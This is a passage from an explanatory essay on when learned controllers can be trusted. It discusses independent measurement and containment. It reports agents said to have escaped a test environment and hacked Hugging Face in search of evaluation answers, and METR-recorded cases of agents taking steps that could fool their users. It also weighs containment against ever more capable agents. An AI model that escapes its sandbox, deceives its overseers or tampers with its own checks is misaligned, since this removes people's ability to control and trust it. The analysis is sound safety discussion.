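- People check the results with a measurement that the agent can't influence.
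- The agent's behaviour in trials is a good guide to its behaviour afterwards.

The good record partly reflects sensible choices about where to use reinforcement learning. Companies deployed learned controllers mainly where these conditions already held, and Rawat lists a narrow range of control and guardrails among the usual features of a field deployment. Doctors, for example, have not let a learned policy control sepsis treatment.

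General agents have already broken some of the conditions. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The test environment was supposed to limit their actions. METR's collection includes five incidents in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review, so a user's check is not always independent of the agent.

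Byrnes objects to relying on containment at all, because it sets people against opponents that keep getting more capable. The objection is serious when an agent can write code or persuade people, since a more capable agent is likely to find more ways around the limits. It is weaker when the agent can only output a short list of numbers and a separate program checks each one. A very capable model restricted to BCOOLER's twelve settings could still change only those settings, though engineers would have less reason to trust its behaviour in a trial. A much simpler program could be harder to contain if it had permission to recalibrate the thermometers.
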